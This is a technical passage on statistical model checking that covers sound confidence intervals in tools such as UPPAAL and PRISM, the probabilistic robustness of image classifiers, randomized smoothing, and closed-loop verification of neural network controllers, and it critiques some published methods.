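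- `9701` is the number of runs. If the user leaves it out, UPPAAL applies the Clopper-Pearson method after every run, which is unsound.
- `<>` means "eventually", and `[]` would mean "always".
- `Robot.Arrived` is true while the process Robot is in the location Arrived.

UPPAAL's error limit α and precision ε are in the options menu, not in the query, and both are 0.05 by default. With these values and no fixed number of runs, UPPAAL needs at most about 411 runs, compared with 738 under the Okamoto bound, and can stop after 72 if the robot never fails. But 72 successes give an interval from 0.95 to 1, which is too wide to check a threshold of 0.99.

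Adding a threshold turns the query into a sequential probability ratio test:

```
Pr[<=20](<> Robot.Arrived) >= 0.99
```

UPPAAL has separate settings, −δ and +δ, for the distances from the threshold to the two edges of the indifference region. PRISM uses one distance for both edges, but the user can move the threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.9925 with a distance of 0.0025 tests 0.995 against 0.99.

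Parameter definitions differ between tools and papers. A value of 0.02 means plus or minus 0.02 in PRISM, where "width" is the half-width of the interval, but plus or minus 0.01 in MultiVeStA, where δ is the full width. On UPPAAL's *Options Menu* page, α is the probability of false positives, whereas Younes and Simmons use α for the probability of wrongly rejecting a property that holds. Setting α and β to the same value avoids this confusion.

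### The defaults in eleven tools

In the paper that recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default statistical methods of eleven tools. They relied on published tool papers, and for five of the tools they also tested a recent version or consulted its documentation. The table gives their results for estimating a probability. "Repeated" means that the tool recomputes the interval until it is narrow enough. A dash here means that the tool does not appear to offer the option.

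| Tool | Version examined | Number of runs given | Precision given |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | tool paper | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| COSMOS | tool paper | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Chow-Robbins |
| FIG | 1.3 | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | tool paper | – | repeated Student's t |
| modes | 3.1.265 | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | tool paper | – | Chow-Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | 1.4.4 | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
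| PRISM | 4.8.1 | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | tool paper | normal | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | tool paper | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | 5.0.0 | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper-Pearson |

Five of eight tools use a sound method when the user sets the number of runs, but only two of ten do when the user sets the precision, and both of those use the inefficient Okamoto bound. Chen's method kept its coverage in the tests by Budde and colleagues, but nobody has proved that it does so for p near one half, and the proof for other values applies only to a one-sided version.

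The developers of modes have since changed its defaults. Version 3.1.273 used the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. Version 3.1.281 uses Clopper-Pearson and, if the user specifies a precision, calculates the number of runs in advance from the worst case. The current manuals for UPPAAL and PRISM still match the table. In 2026, Blando and colleagues described MultiVeStA as adding batches of runs until the interval is narrow enough. They present the result as a statistical guarantee, but this stopping rule is unsound.

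A user can often get a sound result by changing one setting. In UPPAAL, the user adds the number of runs to the query. In PRISM, `-simmethod apmc` selects the Okamoto bound. A PRISM user who wants a narrower interval can fix the number of runs with `-simsamples`, multiply the reported estimate by that number to get the number of successes, and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval separately.

To estimate average costs, UPPAAL and PRISM use Student's t-distribution. COSMOS and Plasma Lab use Hoeffding's inequality when the cost has an obvious upper limit. When it doesn't, COSMOS uses a normal confidence interval, and Plasma Lab returns an estimate with no error bounds. The modes tool now uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality when the number of runs is fixed.

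### A coverage test for any tool

A user can check a tool's intervals by applying it many times to a model whose p is known. In PRISM, the model can be a single random step that succeeds with probability 0.995:

```
dtmc
module coin
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.995:(s'=1) + 0.005:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The property is `P=? [ F<=1 s=1 ]`, the probability of reaching state 1 within one step. The test then has four steps:

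1. Choose the settings for the real analysis, such as 1,000 runs and 95% confidence.
2. Apply the tool 1,000 times with these settings, using a new random seed each time.
3. Count the intervals that do not contain 0.995.
4. Compare the count with 50, the highest average number of misses for a sound 95% method.

If a tool attaches to an external simulator, the user can temporarily replace the simulator with a random-number generator that returns success with probability 0.995. This also tests the adapter and its handling of seeds.

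The binomial distribution gives the number of misses to expect from each method:

| Method | Average misses in 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|
| Student's t (PRISM's default) | 129 |
| Wilson | 38 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 20 |
| Okamoto | 0 |

A sound method would miss 65 or more times in at most about 2% of such tests, so Student's t would almost certainly fail. The Wilson interval passes here even though it is unsound, because its coverage is too low only at other values of p. The user should therefore repeat the test at several values of p, especially those close to the value expected for the real system.

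Budde and colleagues built a similar test into modes and used 5,000 repetitions, which can detect smaller shortfalls in coverage. Their paper gives the coverage as w/m, where w is the number of wrong intervals and m is the number of repetitions, but that ratio is the miss rate, and the coverage is 1 − w/m.

### Running simulations in parallel

Independent runs are easy to spread over many processors, but Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues warn that a tool must avoid introducing bias when it does this. Bias can arise because some runs finish sooner than others.

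Suppose 1,000 processors each start one run of a robot with p = 0.995. Failed runs all end in a collision within the first few seconds, while successful runs take about 12 seconds. If a sequential probability ratio test with 1% error limits counts results as they arrive, it counts every failure before any success and rejects the robot at the fifth failure. At least five of the 1,000 runs fail with probability 56%, so the test wrongly rejects this robot more than half the time, despite its 1% error limit.

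To prevent this, the program can number the runs before they start and evaluate them in that order, storing any result that arrives early. If n is fixed, it can instead wait for all n runs to finish. Discarding runs that take too long causes a similar bias, because long runs may succeed more or less often than short ones.

### When a short script is enough

If the robot's simulator is already a Python program and its monitor returns 1 or 0, the designers need only a loop and a statistics library. After a fixed number of runs, this code computes the Clopper-Pearson interval:

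```
from scipy.stats import beta
n, x, delta = 1000, 996, 0.05
lower = beta.ppf(delta/2, x, n-x+1) if x > 0 else 0
upper = beta.ppf(1-delta/2, x+1, n-x) if x < n else 1
```

For the retrained robot's 996 successes, the script gives an interval of 0.9898 to 0.9989. It uses the same simulator and network as the rest of the project, so nobody has to translate them into another language and risk changing their behaviour. Its interval is also sound, unlike the default intervals of several established tools.

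A dedicated tool is more useful when the simulation or the sampling is difficult. If the timing of an event depends on a continuous quantity, a simple simulation loop can miss the event, a problem the tool may already handle. If the model leaves some choices open, the tool modes can search for schedulers, or ways of making those choices, that lead to bad outcomes. When failures are very rare, modes and Plasma Lab offer importance splitting, which starts extra runs from states close to failure. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues give the example of a probability around 10⁻¹⁹, which no practical number of ordinary runs could measure.

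## Measuring how often a classifier fails under random perturbation

Testing an image classifier doesn't require a simulator, because one run is a single forward pass. Suppose the robot's designers add a camera and a second network that labels each picture "person", "furniture" or "clear floor". Dust, poor light and electronic noise slightly alter every picture, and the designers want to know how often this changes the label.

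Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at an input x as

PR(x) = P( f(x + z) = f(x) )

Here z is a random perturbation from a distribution the user chooses. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and usually each may change by at most γ. PR(x) is the satisfaction probability when each run is one perturbed copy of x.

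Worst-case robustness is stricter, because it requires that no allowed perturbation changes the label. Average accuracy is the share of unperturbed pictures that the network labels correctly, so it does not measure stability. A network can have high accuracy and a PR of 0.9999 at some picture and still fail the worst-case test there.

Some definitions compare the new label with the correct label instead of the network's original label. If the network mislabels a picture and the wrong label never changes, PR is 1 under Zhao's definition and 0 under these definitions.

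### Bounding the rate at one input

To check one image, the designers fix the network, the limit γ and the distribution of z. They then draw n independent perturbations, classify each perturbed copy and count the label changes. The Clopper-Pearson formula converts this count into an upper bound on the failure rate. If 6 of 2,000 copies get a different label, the failure rate is at most 0.0059 with 95% confidence, so PR(x) is at least 0.9941.

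Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. Yet if 299 random neighbours all keep the original label, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the probability falls on neighbours that change it. As with the robot, the number of runs does not depend on the size of the network. Nor does it depend on the number of pixels, because the distribution of the count depends only on n and PR(x).

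In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit Webb and colleagues (2019) with the first formal definition. Webb and colleagues also proposed using multilevel splitting to estimate failure rates too small for plain sampling to measure.

In 2021, Baluta and colleagues introduced PROVERO, a tool that checks whether a network's failure rate is within a threshold. The user sets the threshold, an indifference region just above it and a permitted probability of error. PROVERO first runs tests that need few samples because they distinguish between failure rates that are far apart. It tests closer pairs of rates only if the first tests are inconclusive, so it finishes early when the network's failure rate is far above or below the threshold.

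### One picture, most pictures, or a random picture

The designers could use such samples to support three different claims:

- **One input.** This picture keeps its label under at least 99% of perturbations.
- **The share of robust inputs.** At least 90% of pictures keep their labels that reliably.
- **The joint rate.** If someone draws a random picture and then a random perturbation of it, the network labels the result correctly with probability at least 0.95.

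Two networks can have the same joint rate but very different shares of pictures that they label correctly under at least 99% of perturbations. Suppose one network labels every picture correctly under 95% of perturbations. Another labels 95% of pictures correctly under every perturbation and the other 5% under none. Both have a joint rate of 0.95, but no picture reaches 99% with the first network, while 95% of pictures do with the second. If the second network's failures are all pictures of people in dark clothes, the joint rate doesn't show it.

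The joint rate is the easiest of the three to sample. The designers draw a fresh picture for every perturbation, count the correct labels and compute an ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval. With 9,000 correct labels from 10,000 pictures, the 95% interval is 0.894 to 0.906.

Taking 100 perturbations of each of 100 pictures also gives 10,000 results, but these are not independent. With N pictures and M perturbations of each, the variance of the estimated joint rate is

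V/N + W/(N · M)

where V is the variance of PR between pictures and W is the average of PR(1 − PR). (PR here is the probability of a correct label.) Increasing M shrinks only the second term. For the second network above, W is zero, so 100 perturbations per picture give exactly as much information as one.

The share and the joint rate also depend on where the pictures come from. Zhao points to the operational profile, a software engineering term for the distribution of inputs a system receives in use.

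### When each verdict may be wrong

Estimating the share of robust inputs takes two levels of sampling. The designers sample pictures, and for each picture they sample perturbations to decide whether its PR is high enough. Any of these decisions can be wrong, just as the inner tests for a nested probability operator can be.

Let s be the true share of robust pictures and Q the probability that a random picture passes the test. Let a be the largest probability that the test fails a robust picture, and b the largest probability that it passes one that isn't robust. Rearranged, the limits that Younes and Simmons derived for nested formulas become

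(Q − b)/(1 − b) ≤ s ≤ Q/(1 − a)

Suppose the designers draw 1,000 pictures, perturb each one 299 times and pass a picture only if its label never changes. A picture whose PR is below 0.99 passes with probability at most 0.05, so b = 0.05. If 900 pictures pass, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower limit for Q is 0.883. The share of pictures with a PR of at least 0.99 is therefore at least (0.883 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.877, with 95% confidence. The designers need no further correction for making 1,000 decisions, because b already allows for wrong decisions.

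That holds for the share as a whole, but the designers can't claim that all 900 pictures are robust. If 120 of the 1,000 pictures are not robust, up to 6 of them will be among the 900 on average.

The upper limit is harder to get. A picture with a PR of exactly 0.99 counts as robust, but it fails this test 95% of the time, so a is 0.95 and the limit, Q/(1 − a), is far above 1. The designers can instead limit the share of pictures with a higher PR, such as 0.9999 or more. A picture with a PR of 0.9999 fails only 3% of the time, so the same 900 passes imply that at most about 94% of pictures are that robust. Pictures with a PR between 0.99 and 0.9999 may pass or fail, and the designers can reduce their number only by drawing more perturbations.

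### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim take the joint rate as the basic quantity and call it tower robustness, after the tower law, by which an average of averages is the overall average. They estimate it indirectly, by testing every picture with an exact binomial test, then bounding the share of robust pictures, and then bounding the joint rate from that share.

Let κ be the failure rate tolerated at one picture. If a share s of pictures fail at most that often, and the rest always fail, the joint rate is (1 − κ)s. If the robust pictures never fail and the rest fail only just more often than κ, it is 1 − κ(1 − s). The truth lies between the two:

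(1 − κ)s ≤ joint rate ≤ 1 − κ(1 − s)

With κ = 0.1 and s = 0.9, this range is 0.81 to 0.99. Testing 10,000 pictures with one perturbation each gives an equally sound but much narrower interval, 0.894 to 0.906. Evaluating each picture's PR separately is worthwhile mainly when another method has already produced results for some of the pictures. If a prover such as Marabou shows that a picture has no failures, its PR is 1, and the designers need to sample only the remaining pictures. Mu and Lim describe theirs as the first method that combines proofs and sampling results into one interpretable number.

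They computed their bounds for six training methods on 10,000 test pictures from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The highest lower bound on CIFAR-10 was over 90.6%, for a network trained on the worst part of its random perturbations. The second highest was only slightly above 80%, for a network trained on deliberate attacks.

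These bounds depend heavily on κ and on α, the permitted error of each verdict. With both at the default of 0.1, the published formula cannot give more than 0.736, even if every picture passes, so the 90.6% must come from stricter settings. Part of the looseness comes from a sign error in the proof, which puts 1 + α where 1 − α belongs in the lower bound on s. The published bound on s is still valid, but if 90% of pictures pass with α = 0.1, it is 0.727 instead of the correct formula's 0.889. The formulas also use the pass rate on the test set as if it were Q, so a user should put in a confidence limit instead.

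Mu and Lim are right to prefer an exact test to the Agresti-Coull approximation used in some earlier work, but their example does not show the difference between the two. With two failures in 30 draws, the approximation leads to the conclusion that the failure rate is above 0.01, while the exact test gives no evidence that the rate is *below* 0.01. If both are used to test whether the rate is above 0.01, they agree, since two or more failures would have a probability of only 3.6% if the rate were 0.01.

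### 229 networks under noise and under attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained networks on seven image datasets. They perturbed each test image 100 times and ran several attacks, which search for a perturbation that changes the label. The table shows three versions of one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of at most 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value. The last column gives results for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

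| Training | Correct without noise | Stays correct, noise 0.03 | Stays correct, noise 0.12 | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| With attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The noise columns count only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, while the attack column counts all pictures. Training with attacks looks best in every noise column, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves probabilistic robustness "for free".

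Multiplying the columns gives the share of cases in which a network is correct both with and without noise. At noise of 0.03, this is 92.6% for the standard network (0.949 × 0.976) and 83.5% for the network trained on attacks. At 0.12, it is 44.6% for the standard network and 79.5% for the network trained on attacks. Designers who expect mild noise and no attackers would do better with the standard network, or with the one trained on uniform noise, which reaches 93.3% at 0.03.

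The benchmark also reports the share of pictures with a PR of at least 0.99. For noise of 0.03, this share is 89.8% for the standard network and 98.0% for the one trained on attacks. But 100 perturbations are too few to tell whether a picture's PR is that high. If a picture is counted whenever its label changes at most once in 100 draws, the probability b of counting one with a PR just below 0.99 is 0.74.

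By the formula for two-level sampling, the published 89.8% implies only that at least about 60% of the pictures are robust, at 95% confidence. For the published 98.0%, the lower bound is about 91%. The true shares are probably much nearer the published ones, because the bounds assume that every picture that isn't robust keeps its label with a probability just below 0.99. Testing each picture with 473 perturbations and allowing at most one label change would reduce b to 0.05. If 89.8% of pictures still passed, the lower bound would rise from 60% to almost 89%.

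### Which noise?

The perturbation distribution can matter as much as the network. For the standard ResNet-18, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.1, Zhang and colleagues measured an average PR of 61.7% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise, which produces more large values. The network trained on attacks was less sensitive to the distribution, with averages of 96.6%, 94.5% and 94.3%, respectively.

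All three distributions produce pixel noise that resembles television static. Real cameras also produce blur, glare and tilted pictures, and some researchers have sampled rotations and shifts instead of pixel noise. This changes only the program that draws the perturbation, so the procedure and the number of samples stay the same.

Wang and colleagues address the case where nobody knows the right distribution. They define a more cautious measure, the lowest PR over a permitted set of distributions. This measure equals ordinary PR when the set contains one distribution, and it becomes worst-case robustness when the set is unrestricted, because the set then includes distributions that always return the same perturbation. The user still has to choose the set, and the result depends on that choice.

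To estimate the minimum, they leave the classifier unchanged and train a second, small network to produce damaging noise:

1. The small network outputs the parameters of a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. These can be the same for all pictures or depend on the picture, its correct label or both.
2. A draw from the mixture gives a coarse pattern. The program enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture and keeps every pixel change within the limit.
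3. Training on one set of pictures adjusts the small network to reduce the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival.
4. The program then freezes the learned distribution, samples from it on separate test pictures and counts how often the label stays correct.

The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as the share of images labelled correctly after perturbation. The perturbation limits are in units of 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an ordinary digital image.

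| Source of the perturbation | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned, same for all pictures | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned, depends on label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Learned, depends on picture | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Attack (10 steps) | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

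At the largest perturbation limit, testing with uniform noise suggests that fewer than 3% of labels fail, while 35% fail under a learned distribution. This is strong evidence that uniform noise can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

The estimates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds, although the paper describes its measure as one. Noise that can depend on the picture includes noise that ignores it as a special case, so its minimum should be at least as low. But the table's estimate is 84.2% for noise that can depend on the picture and 73.3% for noise that ignores it, so training must have stopped well short of the true minimum in the first case. In a small experiment with three Gaussian components, the estimate fell from 39% after 100 passes through the data to 25% after 500, and was still falling when training ended.

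A learned distribution, like a scheduler found by sampling, gives only an upper bound on the minimum, so designers can use the result to reject a network but not to certify one.

### What an attacker finds and sampling misses

The obvious objection to probabilistic robustness is that failures can occupy too small a part of the space around a picture for random sampling to hit, yet an attacker who follows the network's gradients finds them in a few steps. In the first row of the PRBench table, the standard network keeps 97.6% of its correct labels under mild noise and none under attack.

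A simplified classifier shows how both can be true. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. Suppose that raising a number by some amount raises the correct label's lead by the same amount for some numbers and lowers it by that amount for the others. An attacker can shift every number by γ in the harmful direction, which reduces the lead by 3,072γ. If each number instead receives independent uniform noise between −γ and γ, the effects mostly cancel out. Each number contributes a variance of γ²/3, so the total change in the lead has a standard deviation of √(3072/3) · γ, or 32γ.

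If the lead is 320γ, random noise changes the label only if it moves ten standard deviations in the wrong direction, and the probability of that is below 10⁻²¹. But an attacker needs only about a tenth of the permitted change. No feasible number of random samples would reveal this weakness, and a Clopper-Pearson limit computed from them would still be correct, because failures under that noise are that rare.

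Zhao replies that worst-case robustness matters for security, where an attacker searches for a harmful perturbation, while probabilistic robustness matters for reliability, where perturbations come from the environment and the failure rate only has to stay below an acceptable level. Wang and colleagues also consider unsophisticated attackers, who try random noise until an attempt succeeds. The failure rate is informative here too, since at a rate of 0.001 such an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average.

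The reply is sound as long as the perturbations the network meets in use come from something like the sampled distribution. The designers can investigate whether this holds for dust on the robot's lens by using real pictures. But PR under random noise is no evidence that the network can handle a visitor who sticks a printed pattern on a table leg to confuse the camera. The reply also doesn't justify calling a network "robust" without naming the noise, because readers may think the network is protected against attackers.

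Sampling can give a worst-case guarantee if the designers are willing to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how in 2019 with randomized smoothing. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture many times and returns the most common label. Suppose the original network gives some label with probability p under this noise. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the noise moves with it, and p can fall. It falls furthest if the noise values that produce the label all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards the other side. In that case p drops to

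Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half, so the label stays the most common, as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Because p is unknown, the procedure replaces it with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001, the best case is that every sample gets the same label, which gives a lower limit of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and a radius of 3.81σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples per image.

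Zhao classes the method with worst-case robustness, even though it draws random perturbations, because it certifies a distance within which no perturbation changes the smoothed label. The chance of error comes only from estimating p. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and can require heavy noise. For example, changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Certifying that distance with 100,000 samples requires a σ of at least 0.46, almost half the range from black to full brightness, and the network would have to give nearly all the noisy copies the same label.

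## Checking a neural controller in closed loop

A controller's output changes what the controller senses next, whereas a classifier's label does not affect which picture comes next. If a robot's network steers slightly too far left, its next distance readings come from slightly further left, and the network must respond to them. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) describes closed-loop verification as the study of the whole system that the network controls through feedback, not the network alone.

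### The parts of the loop

The physical system under control is called the plant. For the robot, this is its body, wheels and motors, together with the floor and furniture. Let x be the plant's state (position, heading and speed), y the sensor readings, u the wheel speeds and w the random disturbances. At each step t,

y(t) = s(x(t), w(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

x(t + 1) = φ(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The sensors s produce noisy readings, the network π turns them into wheel speeds, and the physics φ moves the robot. The disturbances w include sensor noise, wheel slip and any difference between the speed the network outputs and the speed the motors deliver.

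*SMC-ES* uses a similar form, in which the network receives the state directly. The paper defines a scenario as a starting state and a full sequence of disturbances. Nothing else is random, so each scenario produces exactly one run. The designers can save the scenario of a failed run, replay the failure, and check whether a retrained network avoids it. They still need new scenarios to bound p for the retrained network.

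### Wrong decisions and failed runs

A network that rarely makes a wrong decision can still fail often. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. A learned policy might copy an expert in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. If most routes pass through that state, the policy loses most games. The paper therefore recommends simulating many complete games with each policy and comparing the average rewards.

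The robot's network makes 200 decisions in a 20-second run, or 200,000 in 1,000 runs. If 200 of those 200,000 decisions are wrong, the error rate is 0.1%. The share of runs containing a wrong decision could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all 200 errors occur in the same run, to 20%, if each occurs in a different run.

A wrong decision does not always cause a failure. In the middle of an empty floor, the network can correct its steering a tenth of a second later, but next to a table leg it may not have time. So an error rate of 0.1% is compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 20%, even if correct decisions never lead to a collision.

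The error rate also depends on the states in the test set. An expert driver seldom gets close to a wall, so recordings of one contain few such positions. One mistake can take the robot into such a position, where the network has had little training and is more likely to make another. Complete runs account for this, because the network's outputs determine which states the robot reaches.

### One check from start to finish

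For the robot, a closed-loop check could go as follows:

1. **Freeze the controller.** This includes everything between the sensors and the wheels. *SMC-ES*, for example, rescales sensor readings using averages that it updates during training, and those averages have to stop changing before the check.
2. **Fix the input distribution.** A program draws the starting position, the floor's grip and the disturbances for all 200 steps.
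3. **Simulate the loop.** The network acts ten times a second, while the physics may need a hundred or more smaller steps a second to catch brief contacts. If the real network takes 30 milliseconds to compute its answer, the simulated wheels should respond 30 milliseconds late too.
4. **Monitor the property.** The signal temporal logic formula for "no contact until arrival within 20 seconds" marks each run 1 or 0.
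5. **Bound p.** If the designers choose the plan with 913 runs and at most four failures, passing shows with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99.

The bound applies to the controller, plant and input distribution together. If the designers move the same network to a heavier robot, they have to repeat the check.

### Deep Statistical Model Checking

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to Markov decision processes. The trained network picks an action wherever the model leaves a choice open, which turns the model into a Markov chain that a program can sample. The method tests the one policy that the designers intend to use, unlike scheduler sampling, which tries many randomly chosen policies.

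The test problem was Racetrack, in which a vehicle drives across a grid towards a finish line. At each step it can raise, lower or keep each of its horizontal and vertical speeds, changing each by at most one, so it has nine actions. With probability 0.2 the action fails, as if the road were slippery, and both speeds stay the same. A run ends when the vehicle reaches the finish line or hits a wall.

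In the extended account by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, each network took 15 numbers as input, including position, speed and distances to the walls, and had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Training gave 100 points for reaching the finish and deducted 20 to 50 for a crash.

A network can also choose an action that the model does not allow in the current state. Gros and colleagues then move the run to a "stalled" state that it can never leave, so the run counts as not reaching the finish. If the program substituted the best allowed action instead, it would hide a fault in the network.

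They estimated the probabilities of crashing and of finishing when starting at rest from each square of three tracks. For each square, they aimed for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. They coloured the squares by probability to map where each network was safe. On the smallest track, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two it was above 0.5 over large areas, even though these were the networks with the highest training rewards.

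The maps also revealed faults that the training rewards did not show. On one track, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised the average reward and the overall probability of finishing, but in one area near the start that probability fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always started training from the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned the upper one. Starting each training episode from a random square solved this.

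Gros and colleagues stress-tested the network by raising the probability of a failed action from 0.2 to 0.5 without retraining. Some extra crashes were unavoidable under these conditions, so they used an exhaustive checker to compute the best probability of success that any policy could achieve. The network matched it only near the finish line. This comparison separates the network's faults from the difficulty of the task, but it is possible only for models small enough to check exhaustively.

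In the 2022 scaling study, the largest model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per square barely rose with the size of the track, but the time per square grew roughly in proportion to the track's size because the drives were longer. The number of runs depended more on the amount of training. Poor networks, which nearly always crashed, and good ones, which nearly always finished, needed few runs, while networks in between needed many. The study used 158,377 hours of processing time, largely because it covered every square.

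These experiments gave the network the exact position and speed without sensors, and left camera input to later work. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method treats the network as a black box but needs a formal, executable model of the task. In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck extended the Racetrack experiments to compare deep learning with scheduler sampling and exhaustive checking as ways of finding a good policy.

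Also in 2020, Zarei, Wang and Pajic presented *Statistical verification of learning-based cyber-physical systems* at a conference on hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with discrete software. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites their paper alongside related work on comparing several runs of a system at once.

### A map made of many estimates

A map like those of Gros and colleagues contains hundreds of estimates. If it has 400 squares, each with its own 95% interval, then on average up to 20 intervals will not contain the true value. This matters little when a designer is looking for areas where the crash probability is above 0.5, but a great deal when the claim is that every square meets a threshold, or when someone reports the estimate for the worst square.

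Suppose the robot's designers divide the starting area into 400 squares and run 1,000 simulations from each. The true p is 0.995 everywhere, so each square has five failures on average. Even so, the chance that at least one square has 13 or more failures is slightly better than even. For 13 failures, the ordinary 95% interval is 0.978 to 0.993, which excludes the true value. The designers might spend a week studying a square that is no more dangerous than the others.

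The remedy is to give each interval a smaller error probability, as when many schedulers are sampled. Here that probability is 0.05/400, or 0.000125. The interval for the square with 13 failures then extends from about 0.967 to 0.997, which includes 0.995. Keeping the half-width at 0.01 with the Okamoto bound requires 48,402 runs per square instead of 18,445.

This equal division, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the squares share random numbers. D'Argenio and colleagues note that the formula for sampled schedulers, the Šidák correction, requires independent results.

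The designers can avoid most of the correction by using the map only to find suspicious squares, then testing those squares with fresh runs and correcting only for those tests. A single p for a random starting position needs no correction because it is one estimate, but it can hide a small area from which the robot nearly always fails.

### Putting the check inside training

*SMC-ES* (July 2026) alternates between training and checking:

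1. It trains a network to avoid every safety violation on a small set of scenarios, and to earn as high a minimum reward as it can.
2. It checks the network on random new scenarios, where a run fails if the robot violates a safety rule or earns less than the promised minimum, which may be slightly below the one reached in training.
3. If any run fails, it adds failed scenarios to the training set and starts again.
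4. If none fails, it returns the network.

Under the zero-failure rule, certifying with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% takes 459 successful runs. But the loop may perform many such checks, and each gives a bad network another chance to pass. If ten networks in a row each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes a 459-run check is about 9.5%.

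The proof in *SMC-ES* applies the theorem to the last check as though it were the only one. The published networks' certificates may still be valid, because the paper reports that passing took well over 1,000 consecutive successes. A network with a failure probability above 1% has at most a 0.004% chance of 1,000 consecutive successes, so about 230 checks could be run while keeping the total chance of a wrong certificate within the 1% limit. A user who required only 459 successes would lose that margin.

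The experiments used simulated walking machines, including a humanoid. The table compares the verified minimum rewards with the highest average rewards among the ten other training methods.

| Task | Verified minimum | Verified minimum with added noise | Highest average, other methods | Estimated time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 | 10,911 hours |
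| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 | 5,754 hours |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 | 3,205 hours |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 | 2,891 hours |

A minimum is stricter than an average, so the humanoid result is strong. Obtaining it took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 cores, while the other methods with reported times took about 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. The paper states that its humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate does not rule out falls in up to 1% of runs.

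*SMC-ES* also applied the safety part of its check to 25 publicly available networks trained by other methods, and only six passed. A single failure is enough to reject a network, so a check of about 1,000 runs has about a 63% chance of rejecting a network that fails on average once in 1,000 runs. The result therefore does not show that the other 19 fail more than 1% of the time. A Clopper-Pearson interval for each network's failure rate would have been more informative.

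### Building long drives from short ones

A driving system has to handle many combinations of roads, and each new combination normally needs its own simulations. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi et al., 2026) instead simulates short pieces separately (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) and combines the results.

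Multiplying the success probabilities of the pieces of a drive can give the wrong answer. Suppose the rule allows at most one near-stop per drive. On each of two pieces, the car makes no near-stop with probability 0.7, one with probability 0.2 and more than one with probability 0.1. Each piece satisfies the rule with probability 0.9, so multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But this includes drives with one near-stop on each piece, which break the rule. If the pieces are independent, the correct probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.77.

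The method therefore uses a monitor to track how much of the rule each run has used up. The monitor starts in a state such as "no near-stop so far", and the runs of the first piece give the probability of leaving that piece in each state. The program then calculates what happens on the second piece from each of those states and adds up the results.

The cars must also enter the second piece at realistic positions and speeds. Suppose 40% of cars leave the straight road fast, but only 10% of the intersection runs began fast. The program uses importance sampling to correct for this, giving each fast run a weight of 4 and each slow run a weight of 2/3. For continuous positions and speeds, it estimates the two distributions by smoothing the samples. If no intersection run began fast, weighting cannot make up for the missing runs.

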